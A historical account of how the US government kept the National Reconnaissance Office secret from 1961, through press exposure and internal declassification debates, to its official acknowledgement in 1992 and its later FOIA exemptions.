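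The argument did not depend on keeping the Soviets ignorant. In April 1962, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence reviewed what the Soviets could learn by tracking the satellites and reading the American press. In November 1961, a State Department official had even suggested showing Soviet officials a sample Corona photograph. A CIA security officer replied that this would do "grievous damage". In Richelson's reading, the officer's only evidence was a list of the extensive steps the government had already taken to keep the secret.

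American officials also worried that US negotiations over the peaceful uses of outer space might lead to an agreement restricting or banning reconnaissance from orbit. In May 1962, Kennedy ordered a review to make sure this did not happen. That July, the review committee made 17 unanimous recommendations, one of which was to keep tight security around the satellites. In January 1963, Kennedy's staff asked for another study of whether to tell the Soviets anything, but the policy did not change.

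These arguments support not discussing the satellites in public, but they give less reason to hide the NRO from other American officials. That secrecy had a more practical appeal for the people in charge. Perry says that ending public discussion left fewer people knowing about the program and made it harder for outsiders to influence decisions. The Army's committee is an example, because if few people in the Army knew what the satellites were doing, fewer could claim a share in running them.

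### Hiding the office

The NRO had little physical presence at first. When its senior officials held their first full meeting in May 1962, eight months after the founding letter, it had no permanent home for its staff and no central operations facility. That July, Charyk divided the work among existing groups in the Air Force, the CIA and the Navy, which became Programs A, B and C. Program A was in El Segundo, California, Program B was in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, and Program C was in southeast Washington.

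The NRO later ran a Satellite Operations Center in the Pentagon basement. Its partner, the Air Force Office of Space Systems, had a more ordinary name and was four floors above. According to *Vigilance from above* (Canan, 2011), both were closed to anyone without a top clearance.

Charyk's July 1961 papers explained how an office could be run without appearing to exist. The NRO "would not direct anything as an office". Its two heads would use the authority they already held in their own agencies. When Charyk gave an order to an Air Force unit, the unit could treat it as coming from the Under Secretary of the Air Force, so an officer carrying it out did not need to know that the NRO existed.

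The director's public job was useful for the same reason. An Under Secretary was expected to have a Pentagon office, a staff, and regular meetings with generals and contractors. The arrangement continued after Charyk left: John McLucas was both Under Secretary and NRO director in 1972, and Canan says the director has usually held the Under Secretary's post.

Staff likewise remained members of the organizations that had sent them. Berkowitz thinks most of them identified with the Air Force, the CIA or the Navy at least as much as with the NRO. That presumably made their cover easier to keep.

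Officials controlled written information through BYEMAN, a security system set up in 1961. It protected information about the satellites themselves, while the earlier TALENT-KEYHOLE system covered the pictures they took. Each project had its own code word and compartment, and officials cleared people for one project at a time. BYEMAN later also covered the NRO's budget and structure, and the word "BYEMAN" was itself classified.

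The June 1963 memo on the classification of the NRO's name and program also told its recipient to hold a general briefing for the appropriate staff, so that they understood the "covert nature" of the NRO and knew to keep protecting it.

The restrictions could also hinder the work. In January 1962, the senior Defense Department representative at the government's photographic interpretation center complained about the secrecy around a new Corona camera. Other organizations that would have to interpret its pictures, such as the Strategic Air Command, were not allowed to know about it, so they could not prepare. He wrote that national security had "already suffered materially" because of "a very questionable security requirement".

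The money was hardest to hide. By early 1959, the Air Force was paying about 90 percent of Corona's costs, and Perry calls concealing such large sums "abominably difficult". For this reason, one group in the Air Force wanted to give up the secret and move Corona into the service's open space program, but the CIA refused. Under the May 1962 agreement, the CIA paid for the projects it managed and for any secret contracts that supported the open ones. From 1965, a committee of senior officials approved the NRO's budget each December, just in time for the Defense Department to include it in the budget it sent to the White House.

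It is unclear which members of Congress knew about the office in its first years. Congress had heard openly about reconnaissance satellites in the 1950s, but its members may not have been told about the NRO or been able to find its share of the Defense Department's spending. The issue was still sensitive in 1973, when the NRO prepared classified answers to press claims that it had avoided congressional oversight. Richelson thinks the answers were meant for members of Congress who might be concerned.

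By the end of 1963, the NRO was better hidden than the satellites it managed. That December, the *Washington Post* published an article on American space reconnaissance. Albert Wheelon, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told the Director of Central Intelligence that the article seemed to contain nothing new. The press did not name the NRO for another seven years.

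## Known to the press but not acknowledged, 1971–1991

The *New York Times* article that first named the NRO, on 22 January 1971, was mostly about money. Benjamin Welles reported that President Nixon was unhappy with the size, cost and poor coordination of American intelligence and planned to reform it, and he gave estimates of what several agencies spent. He mentioned the NRO in one sentence, which said it spent a billion dollars a year on reconnaissance planes and satellites. A copy of the article is in the NRO's *Analysis of "A $1.5 Billion Secret in Sky"*, a classified file that the office prepared for Congress at the end of 1973.

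Welles gave no sign of knowing that the name was secret, and readers would have taken the NRO for one more Pentagon office in a long list. That may be why nobody followed it up. In April 1971 he mentioned the National Reconnaissance Program in a magazine profile of Richard Helms, the DCI, and nobody followed that up either.

Senior officials could be careless too. On 1 June 1971, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lectured at a military college, and a student asked him about classified information in the newspapers. According to the NRO's *Admiral Moorer's Lecture at ICAF* (1971), he replied that the Soviets could learn all sorts of things from the American press but kept their own information secret, so the United States had to pay for satellite reconnaissance. He also told the students roughly what it cost each year, although the existence of the satellites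 was classified.

### The Senate report and the *Washington Post*

In 1973 a special Senate committee was studying how members of Congress should handle secret documents. Senator Alan Cranston wanted the Senate to know how much money each intelligence agency was requesting, partly to stop other budget items from being inflated to hide intelligence costs. The committee agreed. Unaware that the NRO's name was classified, it asked on the last page of its report, dated 12 October, for separate totals for the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications) and the NRO.

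Senator William Proxmire provided a second clue on 1 December, when he asked the Armed Services Committee to look closely at James Plummer, a Lockheed satellite expert whom Nixon had nominated as Under Secretary of the Air Force. Proxmire saw a possible conflict of interest, because the Under Secretary normally sat on a committee that directed spy satellite programs, and Lockheed was a major supplier. Without naming the NRO, he had described the public job that served as cover for its director.

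Laurence Stern of the *Washington Post* used both clues in his article of 9 December. He estimated the NRO's spending at $1.5 billion a year and reported that congressional investigators were looking into possible cost overruns. Former senior National Security Council staff, who had held clearances for some of the most sensitive intelligence, told him that nobody had informed them about the office.

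The NRO reviewed the article claim by claim. It agreed that its existence had been one of the best-kept secrets in the field. Stern thought the name had appeared in print only once before, in the Senate report, so even he had missed the *New York Times* article. He also wrote that the office's activities were closed to all but a "relative handful" of specialists, and the NRO commented that 86,000 people had access to one or more of its compartments.

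That figure does not measure how many people knew the office's name, because someone could be cleared to see satellite pictures without learning who ran the satellites. Still, far more people had access than in 1960, when the first list for Corona's photographs had hundreds of names.

Stern had quoted a defense official who said that the satellite programs always had enormous overruns. The NRO said this was wrong and that costs grew by an average of 8 percent, including inflation. It also denied hiding from Congress. It said that the chairmen of the House and Senate Armed Services and Appropriations committees could learn whatever they wanted, and that other members of those committees received briefings if their chairman wished. Most members of Congress therefore depended on a few chairmen for information about the office.

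The NRO also found it "curious" that Stern, in exposing the organization, had said its satellites intercepted signals but had not mentioned photography, which was most of the program's work.

On 7 January 1974, the chief of the CIA's Special Security Center sent a list of eight press references to a group studying the NRO's security. The list remained partly secret for decades. The National Security Archive first obtained a heavily censored copy. According to The Black Vault's *History of NRO Security Breaches, January 7, 1974*, the government released everything except one name after the website's creator asked for a new review in August 2019.

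### "Yes, there is an NRO"

The day after Stern's article appeared, the NRO's staff recommended telling reporters that, as a matter of policy, the Defense Department did not discuss reconnaissance. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger and William Colby, the new DCI, agreed on a franker reply, which the NRO (1977) quoted in a later staff memo for its director, Hans Mark. Press officers were to wait until someone asked, then say "Yes, there is an NRO", add that a senior Air Force civilian ran it, and explain that everything else was classified.

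Few people asked. In February 1974, an Associated Press reporter privately asked the Pentagon's spokesman about the NRO after a news conference and got the agreed answer, but the AP published nothing. In April 1975, the CBS program *60 Minutes* sent a list of questions that covered the NRO's budget and the size of its staff. The reply confirmed that the office existed but gave no other details. When the program aired in July, it said only that the NRO was in the Pentagon.

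Officials had prepared a press release acknowledging the office, but according to Richelson, the record of a staff meeting on 5 February 1974 shows that they shelved it. Cleared staff therefore still had to treat the office's name as secret, even though press officers would confirm it.

Different parts of the government drew different conclusions from this. An NRO review committee decided in 1974 that the Senate report was an official acknowledgement and that the name could count as unclassified. The CIA took the same view that February, when it was in court over a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, and dropped its objection to his naming the office. (The NRO's 1977 memo puts this in 1975, but the committee had already described it in June 1974.)

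That summer the CIA's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, printed an article that mentioned both the NRO and satellites for intercepting signals. The article was classified Secret but was outside the compartments meant to protect those subjects. The President's intelligence advisory board asked the NRO whether the rules had changed. In *Security Breach* (1974), the NRO staff complained that the CIA apparently intended to do nothing about the article.

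The stricter view prevailed. In August 1976 the NRO's staff reviewed the matter again and decided that the names of the office and its program still had to be both classified and compartmented.

### The case for silence

Officials kept returning to an objection that Helms had raised in the early 1970s, when he and John McLucas, then the NRO's director, discussed whether to declassify the office. McLucas told Richelson in 1996 that Helms had feared a "slippery slope", in which one harmless disclosure would eventually lead to damaging ones.

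Officials can release one fact and withhold the next, so Helms's argument is incomplete without a reason why they would lose control. A paper on the NRO's management, apparently from the summer of 1973, had set out the pros and cons of making the office public and included draft wording for its charter in case officials decided to do so. A committee under Robert Singel, the NRO's deputy director, did the fuller study, which the NRO (1974) sent to Colby in June. The committee compared seven levels of disclosure, from keeping the old rules to removing the compartments around the whole program, and tried to predict the consequences of each.

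If the government acknowledged the office's name, employees would expect to say where they worked, and the committee thought they couldn't do so unless the government also acknowledged how the office was organized. If it named the director and his deputy, reporters would have two people to pursue, and the deputy would lead them to the CIA. They would then ask about the staff and the budget, since the committee remarked that only groups "such as the Mafia" were known by their names and leaders and nothing else. The contractors' names would come next, and anyone could tell from a name like Eastman Kodak that the satellites took photographs.

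The committee also worried about confirming information merely because it had leaked. Newspaper stories usually mix facts with guesses, and Stern's had missed the NRO's main activity. If officials regularly declassified the parts that were true, reporters and foreign spies could use those decisions to tell the facts from the guesses. Refusing to comment on anything left them to do that on their own.

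A rule of total silence is also easy to follow. Under the old policy, none of the tens of thousands of people with some access had to judge which facts about the NRO were safe to mention. In 1977 the office's staff predicted that if the initials could appear in ordinary classified papers, readers would write their meaning in the margins.

The diplomatic argument had changed since Kennedy's time, when officials feared that the Soviets might attack the satellites. By 1974 the Soviet Union had its own satellites and tacitly accepted the American ones. The committee now worried about other countries. Brazil had proposed a United Nations treaty to regulate observation from space, and friendly governments might stop letting the United States use bases if the satellites became an international scandal. Like the Soviets before them, these governments did not have to protest as long as Washington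 said nothing.

Colby presented the study to the United States Intelligence Board, made up of the heads of the intelligence agencies, on 11 July 1974. He said he strongly wanted to declassify the existence of satellite reconnaissance. General Lew Allen, the head of the NSA, made what the NRO's note-taker considered the most eloquent case against it. Allen pointed out that the government had never denied having the satellites, so the existing policy did not require anyone to lie. He also warned that acknowledging the photographic satellites would lead people to ask about the ones that intercepted signals.

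Together, these arguments are much better than the claim that the NRO's name was still a secret, because they apply even though people knew it. According to them, officials would gain very little by confirming the name, while a mistaken confirmation could not be undone and could damage the country's best source of intelligence on the Soviet Union. Even a small chance of such damage might outweigh the embarrassment of refusing to confirm what the newspapers had printed.

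The other side thought this embarrassment was harmful. Some members of Singel's committee argued that people who had to guard "non-secrets" would take the rules less seriously and become less careful with real secrets. Admiral Vincent de Poix, who spoke for the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services, thought that admitting the photographic satellites existed might even act as a "lightning rod", drawing the attention of the press and Congress away from more sensitive work.

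Events in the 1970s give the slippery-slope argument little support. In March 1973 the Air Force released data from a weather satellite that the NRO had developed, without mentioning the NRO. Later that year the Pentagon began confirming the office's name on request, and the known inquiries produced almost nothing. Defenders of secrecy could argue that a formal announcement would have attracted far more attention than these quiet disclosures, some of which were made to a single reporter. Officials shelved the press release that would have tested this.

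Singel's committee was itself divided. It recommended declassifying the NRO's name and asking the White House to declassify the existence of satellite reconnaissance, if foreign policy allowed. Plummer, by then the NRO's director, accepted only the first recommendation. Four years later, President Carter acknowledged satellite reconnaissance but not the NRO.

### Carter and the satellites

The pressure to acknowledge the satellites came from arms control. In May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which limited the two countries' nuclear missiles. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", a phrase that mainly meant satellites. Nixon's officials had to persuade Congress and the public that the United States could catch the Soviets cheating, but they could not say how.

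Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird proposed in June 1972 that the government admit the satellites existed, since people already knew about them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, rejected the proposal a few days later, according to Richelson's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (2007). That year, officials also considered acknowledging the satellites by releasing the story of Corona.

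In August 1974, Colby sent Kissinger his own recommendation. He wrote that an official asked by a congressman or reporter about checking the treaties had to either break the security rules or seem unwilling to answer. Schlesinger wrote to Colby the next day that there was little to gain and much to lose. The government considered the question again in 1976 and 1977, and each time kept the satellites officially secret. In August 1977, Mark told senior NRO officials that the pressure to declassify something would be "too strong to resist".

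By 1978 Carter was close to a second agreement, SALT II. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, pressed him to declassify the existence of the photographic satellites. Warren Christopher, Vance's deputy, wrote that the aim was to reassure people who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating".

Stansfield Turner, Carter's DCI, also favored the change but was in less of a hurry. In June he had told Secretary of Defense Harold Brown that he wanted to wait some months, until a run of recent leaks was behind them, and then start talking about the satellites casually when someone asked. His staff set out the arguments for a September meeting in the Office of Performance Evaluation and Improvement's *Meeting of the SPRC on Declassification of the "fact of" US Satellite* (1978). They called the "fact of" the "first line of defense for security" and expected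 that giving it up would bring more questions and more requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). They also doubted that the admission would win much support for SALT II unless the government released photographs too.

Carter approved the change on 21 September. Officials then planned how to tell the Soviet Union, American allies and Congress, and wrote answers to 31 questions they expected from the public and press. The fact that the United States operated photographic reconnaissance satellites stayed classified until Carter acknowledged it on 1 October, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

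Two weeks later the State Department reported that the bad reactions some officials had feared had not occurred. A member of Carter's national security staff thought the response was "very good" compared with what opponents had predicted. But a later memo for Turner noted that, as the skeptics had expected, the admission had not relieved public worry about checking compliance with the treaty.

Officials had already set tight limits on what they would say after the speech. CIA officials promised guidance in *Public Acknowledgement of the 'Fact of' Photoreconnaissance Satellites* on the "paradox" of admitting the program while keeping most facts about it secret. Three days before the speech, the NRO reminded staff in *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) that the office itself was "still not officially admissible".

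The line held better than the slippery-slope argument would predict. The government did not acknowledge the signals-collecting satellites until the mid-1990s.

### What Moscow had learned

Soviet intelligence already knew much more than Carter admitted. In 1975, Christopher Boyce, a clerk at the California satellite contractor TRW, began copying secret papers for his friend Andrew Daulton Lee to sell at the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. The papers included information on Rhyolite, a satellite that intercepted signals. Courts convicted both men of espionage in 1977.

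William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold Soviet intelligence the manual for the KH-11, a newer satellite that sent its pictures to the ground by radio almost as soon as it took them. His trial was due to begin within weeks of Carter's speech. Turner's staff thought the trial might force the government to acknowledge satellite photography anyway, and that Carter would lose some of the benefit of announcing it if that happened first. Turner worried that an announcement just before the trial could weaken the prosecution, but the Justice Department did not share his concern.

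These cases did serious damage and could support the argument for strict security around satellite technology, but they don't support hiding the office's name. Boyce and Kampiles had access to technical secrets through their jobs, and refusing to say "NRO" in public could not stop them from selling those secrets. Anyone at the Soviet embassy in Washington could have learned the name from the *Post*. The ability to get satellite pictures back almost immediately stayed classified until June 1987, about nine years after the Soviets bought the KH-11 manual.

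Singel's committee had been fairly open about whom the secrecy kept away. It listed, as one disadvantage of admitting the NRO's name, that this would alert "the total Congress" to activities that a few committee chairmen then kept to themselves. Naming the director would expose him to salesmen and to congressmen who wanted contracts for home-state companies. Describing the organization would bring more audits, investigations and inspections. Other parts of the government might ask why the NRO could buy things so quickly when they could not, or demand that it follow the normal procedures.

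Most of these people could also have read about the office in the newspapers, but a newspaper report gave them little to act on while the government stayed silent. A member of Congress could not easily hold a public hearing on an office that the executive branch would not discuss, and an ordinary company could not bid for its work.

The NRO's managers had a reasonable case for some of this protection. Short lines of approval had helped them build difficult machines quickly, and the committee feared that ordinary procedures would delay the program and make it more expensive. But more audits or questions from Congress would not normally count as damage to national security.

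### Turner's plan and the end of confirmation

Turner tried to settle the matter as part of a larger plan to replace BYEMAN, TALENT-KEYHOLE and several other security systems with a single one called APEX. Papers on the plan from September 1979 proposed declassifying the terms "National Reconnaissance Office" and "National Reconnaissance Program" because they "fail to meet the test of classification".

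In late October, Turner discussed the idea with Brown and then tried to get the intelligence agencies to study it. On 7 November a security official complained that someone at the NRO, whose name the censors removed, was "supposedly helping but in truth is just stalling and doing nothing". Turner's plan was still unfinished when Carter left office in January 1981, and the Reagan administration never carried it out.

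In April 1980 Abraham Wagner, who ran a small research firm in California, sent the NRO a paper that again made the case for declassifying it. He had just finished a study for the Pentagon on what open sources revealed about American satellites. His "Devil's Advocate" paper questioned the assumptions behind the secrecy policy and described four ways of changing it.

In July the paper reached Donald Haas, the NRO's deputy director, and Jimmie Hill, who later succeeded him. The official who passed it on was unconvinced and expected the two men to use it to help block declassification. Wagner had mentioned on the first page that the Pentagon's press office would confirm the NRO's existence, and Haas apparently circled the sentence. The press office later stopped doing so. Richelson suggests that Wagner's paper, though it proposed openness, may have led to this change, but the surviving documents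 do not prove it.

On 1 March 1981, the *New York Times* reported that the new administration was considering declassifying the NRO. Wagner wrote the same day to suggest that officials should at least prepare for the possibility. But an officer on the Pentagon's policy staff thought the article was aimed at "baiting" the government into releasing information that reporters could use to investigate further, which would be a reason to say nothing.

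The NRO stayed officially secret for the rest of the decade, although the press wrote about it freely. In August 1990, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1990) called for the government to declassify the NRO, arguing that absolute secrecy limited public debate and civilian uses of the satellites. The article also identified Hans Mark as a former NRO director.

Turner could not be as direct when he discussed the NRO in an article on the future of American intelligence, published in *Foreign Affairs* in the autumn of 1991. He called the NRO the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency" and explained in a note that its true name was classified, for reasons that were "difficult to comprehend". Twelve years earlier, his own reform plan had found no grounds for classifying the name, and he had since spent a decade out of office.

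## The acknowledgement of September 1992

About a year after Turner's article appeared, the government admitted that the NRO existed. Officials had considered this step on and off since 1973, and even Turner had failed to achieve it when he was DCI. In 1992 the process took about five months, from a new panel's recommendation in April to the announcement in September.

Martin Faga, the NRO's director at the time, had favored the change since before he took office in September 1989. He had worked on the NRO's staff in the 1970s and then spent twelve years on the staff of the House intelligence committee, reviewing the office's budget. In *Mr Martin Faga Interviewed by Gerald Haines* (Haines 1996), he recalled telling Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney that the NRO's existence was "classified, but it's not secret", which he considered a "really corrosive situation". He had found it hard to get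 anyone in Congress to take the office's real security needs seriously when everybody, including the White House, discussed its most basic secret.

Some members of the NRO's review committee had said much the same in 1974, so Faga's opinion alone does not explain why he succeeded.

### Why the proposal passed this time

Fear of a Soviet attack on the satellites had mostly faded by 1974, so the end of the Cold War probably mattered more for its effect on the NRO's budget. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Spy-in-the-Sky Agency Disclosed*, the NRO was spending more than $5 billion a year, and in 1992 Congress cut its budget for the first time. Intelligence officials feared more cuts if mentioning the office in an open hearing remained a crime.

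The NRO also faced a proposal to break it up. On 5 February 1992 David Boren, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, introduced a bill to reorganize American intelligence. The bill would have given the National Security Agency sole responsibility for buying and operating the satellites that intercepted signals, and a new National Imagery Agency the same responsibility for the satellites that took pictures (Boren, 1992, *Intelligence Reorganization Act of 1992*). The two agencies would have taken over most of the NRO's work.

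Boren could not name the office he was proposing to dismantle, so he told the Senate that "a separate office within the intelligence community" bought and ran the signals satellites. He also said the public knew little about how intelligence was organized, "and yet we have to legislate in public".

The secrecy that had once helped the NRO by keeping most of Congress away from it now made the office harder to defend, although its supporters could still do so in private. Robert Gates, who had become DCI in November 1991, described his own plans for restructuring the NRO to Boren's committee in a closed session on 1 April.

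The military had also become a much more important customer. Satellites could now deliver information quickly enough to be useful in battle, and Faga wanted commanders to practice with them before a war. After the 1991 Persian Gulf War, witnesses described serious problems in interpreting satellite pictures and getting them to the people who needed them, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1993 for Intelligence Activities* (1992). Faga said he had held his view since he arrived and the war had not changed it.

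Most combat forces worked with information classified no higher than Secret, while the NRO kept even its name in a compartment. Faga thought the forces had to know at least who the NRO was and what it did. Officials could have met this need without telling the public, by taking the name out of its compartment but leaving it classified. A large part of the armed forces would then have had to guard a name that had been in the newspapers since the 1970s.

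A panel that Gates set up in March 1992 made the proposal that finally moved officials to act. According to The Black Vault, it was to advise him on the NRO's future, including the issues raised by Boren's bill and a similar House bill. Robert Fuhrman, a former chief operating officer of Lockheed, led the panel, which delivered its report in April. Most of its recommendations concerned the NRO's role, its structure and where its program offices should be, but it also recommended declassifying the "fact of" the NRO.

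Lockheed had built satellites for the NRO since Corona, so Fuhrman was hardly an outside critic. Gates also could not put off the question before Fuhrman's panel, because Congress was already considering what to do with the office. Turner's 1979 proposal had been one part of a plan to rewrite the security system, and officials could let it lapse without immediate harm to the NRO.

### Five months of preparation

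By 1 May the NRO's board of directors had given guidance on how to turn a covert organization into an overt one. The staff had to write an unclassified description of the mission, decide which officials to identify, and work out how to handle FOIA requests, since the public would now be able to write to the office directly. Three days later, the security staff and the general counsel's office received their own lists of problems, which included lawsuits and the physical protection of buildings.

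Two working papers of 28 May show what worried the people doing this work. One, a "trial solution", identified four "big issues":

- how to keep the good aspects of the NRO
- how much of its structure to declassify
- how far to relax the compartments in order to support the military
- how to deal with FOIA and other routes to public disclosure

The first item presumably included the short lines of approval that the NRO's managers had defended in 1974.

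The other paper included a "Security Alternative Position", from which Richelson concludes that the NRO's security staff would have preferred to keep the office covert. They would have to enforce the new rules, and total silence was easier to enforce than partial disclosure.

The NRO also asked for an assessment of how other governments might react. Richard Curl, who headed the State Department office that dealt with technical intelligence collection, gave the NRO his recommendation by 27 July. Officials consulted Britain and Australia, and Faga recalled that both encouraged the United States to go ahead.

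Faga considered foreign objections a legitimate concern and the main one remaining. But by 1992 many countries and commercial operators were taking detailed pictures from space, and other governments seemed to accept this reasonably well.

Meanwhile, the Senate intelligence committee had taken up a narrower bill, which would write the NRO into law rather than divide its satellites between two other agencies. The bill would make the office part of the "Intelligence Community", a term no statute had yet defined. The committee still could not print the NRO's name, so the bill called it the "Office of Reconnaissance Support".

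In its report of 21 July, the committee explained that this office already existed under another name, "which is presently classified". It disliked having to use a substitute, partly because a new name might raise doubts about whether the office's legal powers and contracts were still the same. It saw no significant purpose in keeping the office's existence secret, and thought the secrecy limited the use of the office's products and weakened public respect for the classification system. The committee expected the administration to release the real name before the full Senate took up the bill. Congress defined the intelligence community in law that year and included the NRO in the definition.

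Nine days after the committee's report, Faga sent Cheney and Gates a memo titled "Changing the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to an Overt Organization". He cited the Fuhrman panel and the Senate committee, made seven recommendations, and attached an analysis of what the change would mean in ten areas. Cheney and Gates eventually accepted five of the recommendations and rejected the other two, which mainly concerned the signals satellites.

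Gates was willing from the start, but Cheney took longer to persuade. Cheney and Faga knew each other well. Cheney had served on the House intelligence committee while Faga worked there, had taken a special interest in the NRO and had chosen Faga to run it. According to Faga, Cheney worried that "once you do it, you can never back out".

Opponents of earlier proposals had made the same point, but it does not show how likely the announcement was to do harm. By 1992 the press had been using the NRO's name for two decades without any known damage, and the government had acknowledged its photographic satellites fourteen years earlier. Silence had also become a greater disadvantage, because the NRO now needed public support for its budget and closer contact with military commanders.

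Faga told Cheney about his own son, who had graduated from the Naval Academy in 1991. Soon afterward, Faga's hometown newspaper published a long and fairly accurate article about the NRO and his role in it. Security officers worried that the son's shipmates would ask him about it, so they gave him a formal briefing. That evening he told his father that the briefing had gone fine, except that "I never could figure out what the secret was."

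Faga made his case to Cheney and Gates in person on 2 September. His record of the meeting gives his main points, but censors removed the other officials' views before releasing it. The next day, Gates wrote to Cheney recommending that he declassify certain information about the NRO. A second letter, dated 15 September, listed the specific facts to be declassified. On 17 September the Acting Secretary of Defense declassified them by adding a formal declaration to that letter. Donald Atwood announced them to the public on Friday, 18 September.

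### What the government released

The notice gave more detail about the NRO's mission than about the organization. The NRO's satellites and aircraft helped verify arms control agreements, warn of threats, and plan and carry out military operations. The notice named two deputy directors, one of whom, Rear Admiral Daniel March, was responsible for military support. Faga had created that post, according to the NRO's short official biography, *Mr. Martin C. Faga*.

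| Subject | Released on 18 September 1992 | Still classified |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | The NRO's existence, its mission and its place in the Defense Department | Its internal structure |
| People | The director and two deputies | The heads of its directorates and the affiliation of everyone else |
| Satellites | The general fact that it collected intelligence from space and from aircraft | The names of its systems and the existence of its signals satellites |
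| Money | The name of the program that funded it | The size of its budget |
| Location | A Pentagon address and telephone number | Its other sites |

During the summer, officials had considered releasing the NRO's structure, the names of the directorate heads and the existence of the signals satellites. Withholding these partly addressed the fear that one admission would lead to another, but it also left some odd gaps in the official account. The day after the acknowledgement, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that many of the NRO's employees worked at an Air Force base in El Segundo, California, under the name "Air Force Office of Special Projects".

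Outside experts welcomed the announcement but learned little from it. John Pike, a space analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, called it a milestone but added that "it's not like they've told us anything we didn't know". Representative George Brown, a longtime critic of the secrecy, thought it "inevitable and long overdue". Richelson told the newspaper that the government had promised to share more satellite images with civilian scientists, and that doing so was becoming awkward while it denied the existence of the agency behind the images.

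The State Department sent the text to every American diplomatic post on the day of the announcement and told diplomats not to go beyond it when answering questions. They seem to have received few. Faga recalled that a couple of foreign military attachés mentioned the announcement to him, and "that was about it". He also thought the change had greatly improved the NRO's relations with the armed forces. Faga had argued for the decision and so had reason to remember it favorably, but no foreign protest or attack on a satellite is known to have followed.

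### What the staff could say

Managers kept each employee's connection with the NRO secret, at least at first, despite the 1974 committee's prediction that people would expect to say where they worked.

The acknowledgement took some planning. On 8 September the NRO's inspector general, Colonel Dennis Drummond, wrote about what guidance to give the staff. A week later, government employees received interim instructions on their "personal profiles" for the first days of the overt NRO. The instructions covered whether they could admit to working there and which entrances they should use so that reporters would not see them.

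On the day, shortly before the announcement, Faga sent separate memos to government employees, contractors' employees and the heads of the other intelligence agencies. He told them what was about to become public and warned them against disclosing anything else. Staff also received a briefing with a section on "how does it affect you" and another on the risk that more outside attention would expose classified information.

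The announcement allowed officials to refer to the NRO by name in a public hearing or an unclassified letter, but it changed very little about what most employees could tell their neighbors.

### Protecting the files by law

Acknowledging the NRO also created a problem for its lawyers under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The public could hardly request records from an officially secret office, but once the government acknowledged it, anyone could file a request, and the office would have to search its files and justify whatever it withheld.

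The Defense Department first responded by proposing a National Reconnaissance Office Security Act, which no one introduced in Congress. The act would have exempted the NRO from FOIA and other laws that might require it to disclose its organization, its functions or its files on how it collected foreign intelligence. David Addington, the department's general counsel, explained the proposal in an undated draft letter to Thomas Foley, the Speaker of the House. The draft was marked Top Secret, although it asked for a public law.

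Congress later gave the NRO much of this protection in stages. In December 1993 it passed a provision on the disclosure of information about NRO personnel, according to legislative notes on CustomsMobile, a website that carries the text of federal laws. In 1996 it replaced that provision with a broader one, now in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of organizational and personnel information* (2019). Under the broader provision, no law can require the NRO to reveal its organization or functions, the number of its staff, or their names, titles, grades and salaries, unless the President orders otherwise or a limited exception applies. The provision also covers the Defense Intelligence Agency.

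The second part of the protection came on 27 November 2002, when Congress let the NRO exempt its "operational files" from FOIA. The U.S. Code's *Operational files of the National Reconnaissance Office* defines these as files that document how scientific and technical systems collect foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, such as a file on how a particular satellite takes its pictures. A file that holds the only copy of a finished intelligence report sent to its users does not count as operational.

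FOIA already allowed agencies to withhold classified information, so the exemption mainly changes what the NRO must search. Normally, an agency must search for the records requested, review them and release any parts it has no legal ground to withhold. The NRO does not have to search its exempt operational files. A file remains exempt even if the NRO declassifies some of the information in it.

There are three exceptions. The NRO must still search these files when:

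- American citizens or permanent residents ask for information about themselves
- the request concerns a "special activity" whose existence FOIA does not allow the government to withhold
- the request concerns the specific subject of an official investigation into illegal or improper intelligence activity, such as one by a congressional intelligence committee or the Justice Department

Copies in ordinary files also remain open to search, even if the information in them came from an operational file.

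A requester can go to court, but the rules favor the NRO. If he claims that the NRO has wrongly exempted a file, it can answer with a sworn statement that the file still serves an operational purpose. The judge cannot order the NRO to review the file's contents unless the requester disputes that statement with sworn evidence, based on personal knowledge or otherwise admissible in court. Few people outside the NRO could have personal knowledge of a secret file. The requester also has almost no right to demand evidence from the NRO before the judge decides. If he wins, the only remedy is an order for the NRO to search the file and process what it finds under the normal FOIA rules.

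At least once every ten years, the NRO's director and the Director of National Intelligence, who took over the DCI's role as head of the intelligence agencies in 2005, must consider whether to lift any of the exemptions. They must take into account the files' historical value and how much of their contents could be declassified. A requester can sue if they skip the review, but the court can check only that they did it on time and considered those factors, and cannot overrule their decision.

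The NRO soon tried to extend the exemption beyond technical files. In a 2003 memo, officials interpreted it to cover budget, policy and planning data, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NRO Uses “Operational File” Exemption to Stifle FOIA Requests*. The office then refused to give the Federation of American Scientists the unclassified parts of its 2006 budget request, although it had released similar papers before.

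FAS sued. Aftergood (2006) reported in *NRO Operational Files Exemption in Dispute* that the NRO argued its sworn declaration was enough to show that the papers were operational. Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington disagreed and ordered the NRO to process the request under FOIA.

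## The headquarters building and the unspent money, 1994–1996

When Donald Atwood announced the NRO's existence in September 1992, contractors were already building its headquarters in Chantilly, Virginia, near Dulles airport, under the name of Rockwell International, a defense company. The site stayed secret until 8 August 1994, when President Clinton declassified it and four senators held a press conference to complain about its size and cost. A year later, Congress was asking why the NRO had more than a billion dollars unspent.

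### A building without a tenant

Pete Aldridge, the NRO's director for most of the 1980s, wanted to bring Programs A, B and C together so that users would get one answer from the NRO instead of three. All three resisted, according to *Westfields* (Moreno 2015), a history of the building in the NRO's own journal. The Air Force suspected a CIA takeover, the CIA suspected an Air Force takeover, and the Navy expected to lose either way. The Senate intelligence committee later pressed Martin Faga to unite them, and Congress provided $30 million in the 1990 budget for an interim building.

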